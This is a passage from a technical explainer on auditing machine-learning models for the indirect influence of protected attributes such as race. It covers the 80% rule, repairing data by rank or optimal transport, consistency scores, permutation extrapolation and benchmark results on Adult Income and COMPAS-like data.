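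The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A lender that approves 92% of one group and 98% of another has an approval ratio of 0.94 and easily passes. But it refuses 8% of the first group and 2% of the second, so the first group's refusal rate is four times as high.

Feldman and colleagues adopt the 80% rule as the standard that the EEOC advocated, but they note that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" for disparate impact. They judge outcomes rather than the process, which they say follows legal precedent and also lets a company keep its algorithm secret. Others who used the definition did not always repeat their caveats. Watkins and colleagues examined seven software toolkits for measuring fairness and found that six suggested an 80% threshold, some of them for uses well outside employment. The seventh, Microsoft's Fairlearn, did not, and one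 data scientist who found no threshold there took the 80% figure from another toolkit.

The objection to the label "disparate impact" is valid, but it doesn't affect the mathematics. The limit on the gap in approval rates, 1 − 2 × BER, requires neither the 80% rule nor an estimate of β. An auditor who finds that the best BER is 0.48 can report that no model using these features could produce a gap of more than 4 percentage points, and let a court decide whether such a gap would matter.

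The rule may soon lose its official status even in employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of likely intent, and so pressure them to take race into account. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and taking effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding the guidelines would not abolish disparate impact claims in employment, which rest on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.

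To win a claim under Title VII, a worker must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the worker must show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Certification doesn't identify a practice, so a failed test would not establish even that a particular practice causes the disparity.

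### Possible and actual disparate impact

Certification concerns what some model could do with the data, not what a particular model does. Suppose a second lender in the same segregated city collects the same information, including ZIP codes. It ignores ZIP codes and approves everyone whose debts are below a third of their income, which happens to be half of each racial group. Its approval rates are equal, but its data fail the test because ZIP code still predicts race with a BER of 0.20 or less. The first lender's data fail for the same reason, although its approval rates are far from equal.

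Comparing the two lenders' past decisions would show the difference in outcomes, but a model with equal approval rates may still use information about race in ways whose effects cancel out. To measure how much its decisions depend on that information, an auditor has to run the model.

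## Altering the data so that a feature can no longer be predicted

In the second step of their audit, Adler and colleagues obscure race in the other features. Feldman and colleagues, who devised the basic method, call this repair. Most of the examples here remove race, but an auditor can remove any feature in the same way.

### Numerical features

The basic method handles one feature at a time. For a numerical feature, such as a test score, it works as follows:

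1. Find each person's rank within their own group, as a percentile.
2. Look up the value at that percentile in every group.
3. Replace the person's value with the median of those values.

In symbols, let F_g(y) be the share of group g with a value of y or less, and let Q_g(u) be the value at rank u in group g. A person in group g with value y gets the new value

ȳ = median over all groups h of Q_h(F_g(y))

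With two groups, the median is the midpoint of the two values.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented SAT scores. The women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and the men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so they have the same rank and both get the midpoint, 625. (The paper puts them at the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations above the mean is about the 98th. At the 95th percentile, the scores would be about 714 and 482, and both would become 598.)

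Both groups now have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, so the score no longer helps to predict sex. The order within each group stays the same, so a model that prefers higher scores still prefers the stronger women and the stronger men. The order between groups can change. For example, a woman with 650 is one standard deviation above the women's mean, so her adjusted score is 550, which puts her behind the man who originally had 500.

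The median keeps the changes small, as measured by the earthmover distance. Imagine each group's scores as a heap of earth spread along a line. The earthmover distance between two heaps is the least work it takes to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. On a line, a cheapest plan is to move the earth at each rank to the same rank in the other heap. The distance is therefore the average gap between values of equal rank:

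d(g, h) = ∫₀¹ |Q_g(u) − Q_h(u)| du

The auditor wants a single target distribution with the smallest total distance from all the groups. The auditor can find it by taking the median of the groups' values at each rank, because the median of a set of numbers has the smallest total distance from them. With two groups, any target between the two values gives the same total, and the midpoint moves both groups equally. In the SAT example, each group moves by about 75 points on average.

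Real groups differ in size, so their ranks don't match. Feldman and colleagues set the number of ranks to the size of the smallest group, divide every other group into that many buckets, and use the median of each bucket. A very small group therefore makes the altered data coarse for every group.

The method is related to analysis of variance (ANOVA), a standard way to test whether groups have different means. ANOVA's F-test compares the variation between the groups' means with the variation within the groups. If a feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in two groups but different means, obscuring shifts both groups so that their means meet at the midpoint. Adler and colleagues show that in a large enough sample, the F-test will very probably fail to distinguish the groups afterwards, and they describe their procedure as a generalization of ANOVA. Obscuring matches the groups'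 whole distributions, while the F-test compares only their means.

### Categorical features

ZIP codes have no natural order, so applicants can't be ranked by them. Adler and colleagues instead treat every change of category as equally large, so the earthmover distance depends only on how many people have to change category. The target share for each category is the median of its shares across the groups.

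In the hypothetical lender's city, 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 live in South, so the target is 50%.

| | South before | North before | South after | North after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 400 | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Group 1 | 100 | 400 | 250 | 250 |

The procedure moves 150 people in group 0 from South to North and 150 people in group 1 from North to South. ZIP code then predicts race no better than chance. In the second city, it moves nobody because each ZIP code already had 250 people from each group. Obscuring therefore detects the difference between the cities that shuffling missed.

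The choice of which 150 people to move is arbitrary, so the altered record of any one applicant means little.

With more categories, the auditor uses a minimum-cost flow algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to ship goods from places with a surplus to places with a shortage. The median shares may not add up to 100%. Suppose a city has three groups and three ZIP codes, and each group has 80% of its members in a different ZIP code and 10% in each of the others. The median share for each ZIP code is 10%, so the three medians account for only 30% of each group. The procedure puts the other 70% of each group into a pool and assigns them at random in proportion to the medians, so each ZIP code ends up with about a third of each group.

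### Removing a numerical feature

If the removed feature is numerical, such as age, and an auditor treats each exact value as a separate group, many groups may be too small to rank. Adler and colleagues instead sort the values into bins and treat each bin as a group. They choose the bin width with the Freedman–Diaconis rule, which sets it to twice the range of the middle half of the values, divided by the cube root of the number of people. For 1,000 applicants whose middle half spans 20 years of age, each bin covers four years.

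The other features may still reveal where someone falls within a bin. Adler and colleagues accept this because the finer digits of a measurement are often just error. This reasoning fits their example, scientific measurements, better than it fits age, because a lender's model could treat people two years apart differently.

### Partial obscuring

An auditor can also alter the data only partially. The simplest version replaces each value y with (1 − λ)y + λȳ, where ȳ is the fully altered value and λ, from 0 to 1, is the degree of obscuring. With λ at 0.5, the woman's 750 becomes 687.5 and the man's 500 becomes 562.5. Feldman and colleagues also tried moving each value part of the way in rank among the groups' values. This second version can reverse the order of two people in the same group, but it gave similar results to the first.

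Moving the data halfway doesn't necessarily remove half the information. Suppose everyone in one group scores 60 and everyone in the other scores 40. Moving both groups halfway to the midpoint of 50 gives scores of 55 and 45, which still identify everyone's group.

del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, propose an alternative called random repair, which fully alters a randomly chosen share λ of people and leaves the rest unchanged. This shrinks the total variation distance between the groups by the factor 1 − λ. In the lender's city, random repair with λ at 0.5 would cut the distance from 0.6 to 0.3 and raise the lowest possible BER from 0.20 to 0.35.

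### The cost of training on obscured data

Feldman and colleagues wanted companies to train new models on the altered data, so they measured how much the changes reduced its usefulness. They defined usefulness as 1 minus the balanced error rate of predicting the recorded outcome, so guessing scores 50%. On the Adult Income data, fully obscuring gender lowered the usefulness of a support vector machine from about 74% to 72%. On the German Credit data, obscuring age lowered it from about 72% to 50%.

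The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the outcomes recorded in each dataset. The collapse on German Credit is still surprising, because obscuring keeps the order within each age group, so a feature that separated good from bad risks within a group should still do so. The dataset is small and many of its features have only a few values, so coarse ranks may have contributed.

Obscuring two protected attributes at once need not double the loss of utility. When Feldman and colleagues treated each combination of gender and race in the Adult data as a separate group, the loss was close to the larger of the two losses from obscuring each attribute alone. They think this was partly because the dataset is large enough for each subgroup to have plenty of members.

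Lower accuracy is not always bad, because if the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination, part of a model's accuracy comes from reproducing it. The two datasets are also poor guides to what a lender would lose. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found both unsuitable for comparing methods of reducing bias. It also documents a ready-made version of the procedure, the "Disparate Impact Remover" in the AIF360 software toolkit, which handles only protected attributes with two values.

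### Complex proxies can survive

The procedure's main flaw is that it alters features one at a time. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore "cannot guarantee that all influence can be removed".

Suppose a lender's file contains two yes/no features, A and B. Each is "yes" for half of the people in each racial group. But the two answers always match for people in group 0 and always differ for people in group 1.

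| | A yes, B yes | A no, B no | A yes, B no | A no, B yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 1 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |

Neither feature predicts race on its own, so the procedure leaves both unchanged, even though together they predict everyone's race correctly (a BER of 0). A model that approved only people whose answers differ would approve everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0, but the audit would find that race had no influence on it. In the city with the river, address and branch form the same kind of complex proxy.

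Less extreme cases are probably more common. Because the procedure keeps everyone's rank within their group, it preserves how features vary together within each group. If debt rises with income in one group but not in the other, that difference remains in the altered data, and a predictor can use it to guess people's group.

Researchers alter features separately despite this problem. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) explains that adjusting features separately doesn't make them jointly independent of a protected attribute. It describes a method that does, but adjusts features separately in its own application. An auditor who does the same should at least train a new predictor of race on all the altered features together, because the alteration has failed to obscure race if that predictor beats chance.

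Checking the altered features one by one would not be enough, because pairwise measures of dependence miss joint relationships. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) adds a correction term to its measure to capture them.

### Altering features in sequence

Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, adjust the features one at a time. They adjust the first for race, the second for race and the adjusted first feature, and so on. At each step, they estimate how high a person's value ranks among people of the same race with the same values for the features already adjusted. They replace the person's value with the one at that rank in the whole population. If those estimates are exact, the adjusted features are jointly independent of race.

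In the yes/no example, A stays as it is. Race and A together determine B, so everyone with the same race and the same A is tied on B. Johndrow and Lum break such ties by drawing a rank at random, which turns B into a coin flip, so race can no longer be predicted from A and B. If the auditor had started with B, A would have been randomized instead, so the order affects which feature loses its information.

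They compared the methods on 10,000 simulated people, with two features that rose together much more strongly in one group than in the other. A model trained on the original features, but not on group membership, made very different predictions for the two groups. Adjusting each feature separately narrowed the difference, but one group still had many more very high predictions. After sequential adjustment, the predictions had almost the same distribution in both groups.

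Johndrow and Lum used criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether people would be arrested again within two years. The features were age, sex, the number of prior offences and three counts of juvenile charges. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave Black defendants much higher risk estimates even without race as an input. Training it on adjusted data almost eliminated the racial differences in its estimates and lowered its AUC only from 0.72 to 0.71.

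The adjustment also changed which people the model misclassified. The table gives the false positive rate, the share of people without a new arrest whom the model had predicted would be arrested.

| | Original data | Adjusted data |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 24% | 18% |
| White | 13% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 12% | 19% |

The adjustment made the rates more similar but widened the gap between groups in how often a prediction of re-arrest was correct. These predictions were correct for 71% of Black and 67% of White defendants before the adjustment, and for 75% and 63% after it. Johndrow and Lum give these figures little weight because arrests are a biased record of crime. For example, police arrest Black drug users at several times the rate of White users, although public health researchers estimate that Black and White people use drugs at about the same rate.

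The chain depends on a good statistical model at every step, and Johndrow and Lum advise against automating it. They checked their result mainly by measuring the association between pairs of variables, which would miss a complex proxy like A and B. The similar predictions are better evidence, but only for the models Johndrow and Lum trained.

The chain also makes the adjusted features independent of each other, which removing race doesn't require. In the Broward data, age would no longer limit the number of prior offences, so the altered data could include a 19-year-old with 20 of them. This matters less if the auditor retrains the model. Without retraining, the model's outputs might change because the combinations are strange, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the change to race.

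### Orthogonal projection

Adebayo and Kagal (2016), in *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models*, use a simpler calculation. They treat each column of data as a vector and subtract the part that points in the same direction as the removed feature. If r is the removed feature and x is another feature, the altered version is

x* = x − [(r · x) / (r · r)] r

If x and r both have a mean of zero, the altered feature x* is the residual from a linear regression of x on r, so it is uncorrelated with r. Any weighted sum of the altered features is also uncorrelated with r, so the method removes every linear complex proxy at once. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) finds that if all the variables are jointly Gaussian, this residual is also the solution that moves the data least.

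Outside that special case, the projection removes only linear correlations. For example, a group with a wider spread of incomes would still have a wider spread afterwards. Adebayo and Kagal therefore add nonlinear transformations of each feature, such as logarithms and powers, to the data. These transformations wouldn't help with A and B, because race depends on the combination of the two features and neither is correlated with race on its own.

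The researchers applied the method to a European bank's model for setting credit limits, using data on 400,000 customers. Three ranking methods all showed that the model depended little on gender. The result is reassuring about simple linear proxies, but the researchers had no known right answer to check it against. Fairlearn, another software toolkit, includes CorrelationRemover, a method that Defrance and colleagues describe as most appropriate for linear models.

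### Moving all the features together

The earthmover approach also works for several features at once. del Barrio and colleagues treat each person as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, so each group forms a cloud of points. They then move both clouds to a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of the two distributions. This uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. If the groups are the same size, the auditor can pair each person in one group with someone in the other to minimize the total squared distance between partners, and then move both partners' points to the midpoint between them.

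To apply this to A and B, we can write "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Group 0 is then at the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and group 1 is at (0, 1) and (1, 0). One of the pairings with the smallest total distance matches (0, 0) with (0, 1), and (1, 1) with (1, 0). The midpoints are (0, ½) and (1, ½). Half of each group moves to each midpoint, so race can no longer be predicted from A and B. But everyone now has a B of ½, which is neither yes nor no, and a model that has already been trained might not accept it.

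Altering the data this way should reduce accuracy less when the groups are closer together in the original data. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) cites a 2019 theorem by Gordaliza and others that limits how much accuracy the best possible classifier can lose. The limit is proportional to a measure of how far the groups' distributions are from their barycenter.

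A pairing covers only people already in the data, so a new applicant would have no partner. De-Diego and colleagues extend the pairing to a smooth map that applies to anyone, as long as the population doesn't change. The map keeps a version of the order-preserving property that ranks have in one dimension. The researchers report satisfactory results on simulated data and the German Credit dataset.

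Group labels are often scarce, so *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) uses a small research sample that includes them to learn how to transform the data, then applies that transformation to a larger archive.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, lists the barycenter approach among the ways to prepare data for fairer models. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) tests a related method on simulated data with one feature that depends on a person's group and another that doesn't. The method removes the group difference and keeps the neutral feature's predictive information. The test is easy because the two features are unrelated, whereas a real ZIP code combines group information and neutral predictive information in a single feature.

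### Separating a feature from everything else

In *Disentangling Influence* (2019), Marx, Phillips and colleagues use neural networks to rewrite the data so that the removed feature is separate from everything else. An encoder turns each person's record into a list of numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the record from that list and the removed feature. As in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment with tweets, the encoder trains against an adversary, which here tries to predict the removed feature from the list alone. If training succeeds, the list describes everything in the record that is independent of the removed feature.

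The auditor then attaches the decoder to the front of the model. When the auditor changes race and keeps the list fixed, the decoder changes all the proxies for race together, and the model produces a decision for the new record. For A and B, the list could contain just A. The decoder would set B equal to A for group 0 and to the opposite of A for group 1, so changing race would change B. The audit would correctly find that race determines the decisions of a model that approves people whose answers to A and B differ.

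To measure the response, the researchers used SHAP, a common method for estimating how much each input contributes to a particular output. Unlike Adler and colleagues' procedure, theirs gives a result for each individual, can handle images, and doesn't need to sort numerical features into bins.

The first test used 5,000 simulated records and a model that added two random numbers, x and y. The data included perfect proxies, such as 2x and x², and some irrelevant noise. SHAP on its own attributed influence only to x and y, which is correct for direct influence. With a perfect encoder and decoder built by hand, the audit attributed as much influence to the proxies as to x and y, and none to the noise. With trained networks, the results were similar but less exact, and the noise wrongly appeared to influence some predictions.

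A test on images was less successful. The model had to recognize hearts among pictures of hearts, squares and ellipses. The audit correctly ranked shape above position, size and orientation, but estimated that shape had only a small influence. The rebuilt images were close to the originals, but the model often made different predictions for them.

On the Adult Income data, the audit found much more influence from sex than SHAP did on its own. It also found a large influence from being married or a husband, which Adler and colleagues' older method largely missed. Marx and colleagues suggest that this is because the older method detects only pairwise relationships. But the older method found more influence from age, and the audit's errors in rebuilding age suggest that it may have missed some of that influence. Nobody knows the true influences in the Adult data, so the comparison can't show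 which method is more accurate.

To check whether the list still contains information about the removed feature, the researchers divide the adversary's average squared error by the feature's variance. A result of 1 means that the adversary does no better than always guessing the average, and a lower result means that some information remains. On the Adult data, the results were further from 1 for some features with rare values. Even a result of 1 would not prove that the feature can no longer be predicted, because a new predictor might still predict it better, as one did with the tweets. The auditor also has to train a new set of networks for each removed feature.

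### Using altered data for real decisions

All of these methods require each person's group, at least in the training data. Most also require it for every record they alter, because the change depends on the group. In the SAT example, a man's score of 500 becomes 625, while a woman's 500 becomes 437.5.

Altering the data for an audit affects nobody's application, because the altered records are used only to test the model. If a company used them to make real decisions, it would treat two people with identical scores differently because of their sex, which looks like disparate treatment. Feldman and colleagues note that the *Ricci* ruling makes any such repair circular, because an attempt to avoid disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids adjusting employment test scores on the basis of race or sex.

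One way to alter the data without knowing each person's protected feature is to rank people within groups that the law doesn't protect. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a Texas law that admitted the top 10% of every high school class to the University of Texas. Because schools differ in their racial make-up, ranking students within each school reduced racial differences in admission without the university needing to know any applicant's race. This ranking would remove all traces of race only if school accounted for all the racial differences in the students' records.

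## Measuring a feature's indirect influence on a fixed model

After obscuring race in the data, the auditor reruns the unchanged model and compares its new outputs with the old ones. Adler and colleagues call the whole procedure gradient feature auditing because it removes each feature gradually.

### The algorithm

The auditor needs to be able to submit records to the model, and needs a sample of records like the ones it handles in practice. The sample must include every feature under audit, so it must include race even if the model doesn't use it. For each feature in turn, the auditor takes these steps:

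1. Set the degree of obscuring, λ, to 0.
2. Alter all the other features to that degree, so that they reveal less about the removed feature.
3. Run the model on the altered records and measure how often its outputs are correct.
4. Raise λ by 0.1 and repeat until λ reaches 1.

If the model takes the removed feature as an input, the auditor has to obscure that feature too. Adler and colleagues describe altering only the other features, but their results imply that they also obscured the removed one. When they removed the only feature that one of their models used, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

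With 14 features, the auditor runs the model on the original data and 140 altered versions. The work grows quickly with the number of features, because the auditor has to adjust every feature for every other one. Adler and colleagues' audits took between 13 seconds and just over three hours, including the time to train the models. The slowest audit was of a neural network on a chemistry dataset with 273 features.

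The eleven measurements for each feature form a curve of accuracy against the degree of obscuring. The feature whose full removal lowers accuracy the most ranks first. The ranking makes it easier to compare the audit with other methods, whose scores may be in different units.

Results from partly obscuring a feature can be misleading. Suppose everyone in group 0 has a score of 40, everyone in group 1 has a score of 60, and a model approves scores of 45 or more. Fully obscuring race gives everyone a score of 50. Group 0's scores reach 45 when λ is 0.5, so all of group 0's decisions change at that point and none change before it. An auditor who stopped at λ = 0.4 would conclude that race had no influence.

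### The influence score

The score uses only the two ends of the curve:

influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the fully obscured data

Here, accuracy is the share of the model's outputs that match the recorded outcomes. The paper contains two slips in its definitions. Its example of a formula for accuracy is

(1/n) Σ 1[yᵢ ≠ f(Xᵢ)]

where yᵢ is a person's recorded outcome and f(Xᵢ) is the model's output. This counts the wrong outputs, so a feature's influence would be negative whenever removing it harmed the model. The "≠" should be "=".

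The other slip is in the definition of when a feature counts as removed. The paper requires every possible predictor of the feature to have a BER above some level ε, and suggests an ε "above 0.5" for features with two values. No data could meet that requirement, because guessing the same value for everyone always gives a BER of exactly 0.5. ε has to be slightly below 0.5.

An auditor shouldn't add up the scores of different features. If two features are perfect proxies for each other, removing either one also removes the other's information, so both get credit for the same influence. Marx and colleagues warn that their scores, which have the same property, don't divide a model's prediction into parts, although comparing them still makes sense.

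### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is a poor measure of influence when the model itself is poor, because a model that is barely better than guessing has little accuracy to lose. If the model has memorized quirks of its training data, altering the data can also change its accuracy in arbitrary ways, and partly obscuring a feature sometimes improves it. Adler and colleagues therefore propose measuring consistency, the share of the model's original outputs that stay the same after the data is altered. Consistency always starts at 100%, and the influence score becomes 1 minus the consistency on fully obscured data. On a small credit dataset where the accuracy curves were too noisy to rank the features, the consistency curves fell smoothly.

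Measuring consistency also does not require reliable outcome data. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and other records, such as arrests, may reflect past discrimination.

Even with perfect records, accuracy can miss a large influence. Suppose that in the hypothetical lender's segregated city, half of the applicants in each group and each ZIP code would repay. The lender approves everyone in North and no one in South, so about half of its decisions are correct. After the auditor obscures race, about half are still correct, and the influence of race on accuracy is about zero. But many applicants have received a different decision:

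| Degree of obscuring | Approval rate, group 0 | Approval rate, group 1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 65% | 85% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 70% |

Halfway obscuring moves 75 people in group 0 from South to North and 75 people in group 1 from North to South, which changes 150 of the 1,000 decisions. Full obscuring changes 300. Race therefore has an influence of 0.30, even though the model doesn't use it. If the two groups lived in entirely separate ZIP codes, the influence would be 0.50.

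The consistency score doesn't show which group the lender favours. Here, 150 people in group 0 gain approval and 150 in group 1 lose it, but the score would be the same if the lender favoured group 0 instead. An auditor should report each group's approval rates alongside the score.

The score can also depend on chance, because the auditor chooses arbitrarily which people to move between categories. If the lender also required a minimum income, moving 150 people with low incomes to North would change no decisions, while moving 150 with high incomes would change all 150 decisions. The auditor can repeat the audit with different random choices and report the range of scores.

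### Direct influence

Henelius, Puolamäki and colleagues (2014), in *A Peek into the Black Box*, measure direct influence by shuffling features and finding the share of predictions that stay the same. They call this share fidelity, which is essentially the same measure as consistency. To find groups of features that a model uses in combination, their GoldenEye algorithm checks whether breaking up a group lowers the fidelity.

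Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, generalize the idea. They choose a quantity of interest, Q, such as the share of women whom a model would hire, and define the influence of an input as

Q with the original data − Q with that input replaced by random draws

Their example is a moving company whose hiring model takes gender and the ability to lift heavy weights as inputs. The two are correlated, so the model hires men more often. If randomizing gender doesn't change the share of women hired, but randomizing lifting ability raises it, the model relies on lifting ability rather than gender. This matters legally because the company might be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

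Datta and colleagues also trained models on the Adult Income data with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression, removing gender reduced its direct influence from 0.036 to zero, but the mutual information between gender and the model's predictions fell only from 0.045 to 0.043.

Randomizing one input at a time can miss influence. If a model approves only people who are both old and rich, changing either feature alone makes no difference for someone young and poor. In the Adult data, more than half of the 19,537 people that Datta and colleagues examined had no single feature that influenced their result. They therefore also randomize sets of inputs and average each input's contribution across the sets, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that SHAP is also based on.

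Which method to use depends on the question. The table shows four tests applied to the segregated city and to the second city, where each ZIP code has 250 people from each group.

| Test | Question | Segregated city | Second city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomize race | How many decisions depend on the race column? | 0 | 0 |
| Randomize ZIP code | How many decisions depend on ZIP code? | 0.50 | 0.50 |
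| Randomize ZIP code and compare the approval gap | How much of the gap comes from using ZIP code? | 0.60 | 0 |
| Obscure race | How many decisions depend on what the inputs reveal about race? | 0.30 | 0 |

Datta and colleagues' test of the approval gap also distinguishes the two cities. It randomizes one input at a time, so it suits an auditor who wants to know which input produces the gap. But if several inputs carry the same information, randomizing one leaves that information available through the others.

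Adler and colleagues demonstrated this with 6,000 numbered records, the first 3,000 in one class and the rest in another. Feature A was the record's number, B was twice A, and C was the negative of A, so each was a perfect proxy for the other two. The data also included a random feature and a constant. A decision tree used only A, while a support vector machine used all three. The table shows how many predictions stayed the same.

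| Feature | Tree, shuffled | Tree, obscured | Support vector machine, shuffled | Support vector machine, obscured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 87% | 50% |
| B | 100% | 53% | 87% | 50% |
| C | 100% | 53% | 88% | 50% |
| Random | 100% | 96% | 99% | 97% |
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shuffling correctly showed that the tree used only A. For the support vector machine, shuffling made each proxy look fairly unimportant because the other two still carried the same information. Obscuring showed that the predictions depended on information that all three features shared.

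The random feature should have had no influence, but obscuring it changed 4% of the tree's predictions. The paper suggests that an overfitted model could use the random feature to identify individual records, but this tree uses only A, so that can't explain the result. A more likely cause is that the values of A differed by chance between the bins of the random feature, and evening out those differences pushed some records across the tree's cut-off. An influence of a few hundredths may therefore be due to chance. An auditor can add random columns to the data and measure their influence for comparison.

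The software library FairML also audits a fixed model for indirect influence. It changes one input and applies orthogonal projection to the others. Fast Forward Labs' *FairML* (2017) uses age and education to show why the other inputs need adjusting, since few 16-year-olds have PhDs.

### Records unlike any in the training data

One objection to all these methods is that the altered records may describe people unlike anyone in the training data, such as the 16-year-old with a PhD or the 19-year-old with 20 prior offences. The model then has to extrapolate, and its output may change for that reason alone.

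*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examines this problem for shuffling. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome depended on one feature, and a second feature was strongly correlated with it but had no effect of its own. Where random forests had training data, their predictions depended little on the second feature. In the empty regions, where one feature was high and the other low, their predictions depended on both. Shuffling moved many records into those regions, so the irrelevant feature looked important.

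The size of the error depends on the type of model. In a simulation with ten features, random forests and neural networks overrated two correlated features, while linear regression ranked all ten correctly.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, find that SHAP has the same weakness. One of their remedies is to transform every feature to follow a bell curve, predict one feature from the others, and shuffle only the prediction errors. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula describes how the features are related.

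This remedy doesn't help an auditor look for proxies, because it preserves the relationships between features by design. In the segregated city, it would resemble shuffling ZIP codes separately within each racial group. About 320 decisions would change, but 80% of group 0 would still live in South and the approval gap would still be 60 points. The result would measure what ZIP code contributes beyond its link with race, which is almost the opposite of what the auditor wants to know.

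Obscuring probably causes less extrapolation than shuffling because it keeps everyone's rank within their group. A person with the highest income and the highest debts in a group still has both. But obscuring can also produce unrealistic records, especially with categorical features. If a file lists marital status in one column and "husband" or "wife" in another, obscuring sex makes husbands equally common among men and women. Because the procedure alters each column separately and chooses arbitrarily which records to change, it could create a husband who has never married.

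The other remedy is to retrain the model on the altered data, so that it no longer has to extrapolate. In *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, a later version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) say in the subtitle that variable importance "requires at least one more model". An outside auditor usually can't retrain a lender's model, so Adler and colleagues tested whether retraining was necessary. Using the 6,000 numbered records, they compared the usual audit with one in which they retrained the model each time they obscured the data. For both a decision tree and a support vector machine, removing each feature lowered accuracy by about the same amount whether or not they retrained the model.

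This is weak evidence that extrapolation doesn't matter. Fully obscuring A, B or C squeezes all three into a narrow range and leaves almost nothing to distinguish the classes, so any model would do little better than guessing, retrained or not. The decision tree also used only one feature, so unusual combinations of features couldn't have affected its predictions. The experiment didn't include a proxy like a real ZIP code, which carries both racial and legitimate information.

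The fixed and retrained models also behaved differently when the data were partly obscured. The retrained tree could switch to whatever information remained, so its curves for A, B and C stayed close together. The fixed tree kept its original cut-off, and its curve for A separated from those for B and C. Retraining shows how well some model could do without the removed information, but an audit of a lender concerns the model the lender uses.

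An auditor can check for extrapolation by training a predictor to distinguish the altered records from the originals, using only the model's inputs. In the segregated city, the predictor would do no better than chance, because 500 people live in each ZIP code before and after the alteration. If the predictor can easily tell the records apart on a real dataset, some of the measured influence may come from records that the model would never receive in practice.

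### Influence and causation

The score measures a statistical dependence, even though "the influence of race" sounds like a causal effect. In the experiment with numbered records, B had an influence of 0.47 on the decision tree because A could be predicted from B. The tree used only A, so changing B would not have changed any of its predictions.

The rerun is an experiment on the model, since altering the ZIP codes causes the decisions to change. But the link between race and ZIP code is a pattern in the data, and the auditor doesn't need to know what caused it. Estate agents might have steered group 0 towards South because of race, or group 0 might have arrived in the city later, when only South had homes for sale. The influence score would be 0.30 in both cases, although a definition of proxy discrimination that requires a causal link to race might treat them differently.

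The score also depends on the population, which is why the same lending rule gets different scores in the two cities. Adler and colleagues warn that a substantial change in the data would affect their audit, so a lender that starts lending in a new city would need a new audit even if its model stayed the same.

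## What the audits found on benchmark data and on COMPAS

Adler and colleagues tested their audit on four datasets and then on imitations of COMPAS, a score many American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of rearrest. They audited a decision tree, a support vector machine and a neural network for each of the four datasets. The experiments date from 2016 and 2017, and the models were simple. For example, the neural network for the Adult Income data had a single layer, so it was little more than a logistic regression.

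The right answer was known only for the 6,000 numbered records, in which features A, B and C are perfect proxies for one another. The audit found that answer, since removing any of the three features lowered the accuracy of all three models to about 50%. Nobody knows the right answer for real data, so the researchers could only compare those results with other measurements.

### Predictability and influence in the Adult data

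For the Adult Income data, the researchers measured how well two tree-based models could predict each feature from the rest. They compared these results with the audit of a decision tree that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows ten of the 14 features. A lower percentage means more influence.

| Feature | Predictability from the other features | Predictions unchanged after shuffling | Predictions unchanged after obscuring | Accuracy after obscuring |
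|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | 0.16–0.21 | 94% | 56% | 55% |
| Education (category) | 1.00 | 98% | 65% | 65% |
| Education (number) | 1.00 | 92% | 65% | 65% |
| Capital loss | 0.09–0.16 | 98% | 71% | 68% |
| Age | 0.65–0.68 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Marital status | 0.74–0.76 | 87% | 82% | 77% |
| Survey weight | 0.15–0.22 | 99% | 83% | 77% |
| Relationship | 0.69–0.70 | 99% | 84% | 81% |
| Sex | 0.62 | 100% | 87% | 82% |
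| Race | 0.23–0.25 | 100% | 92% | 83% |

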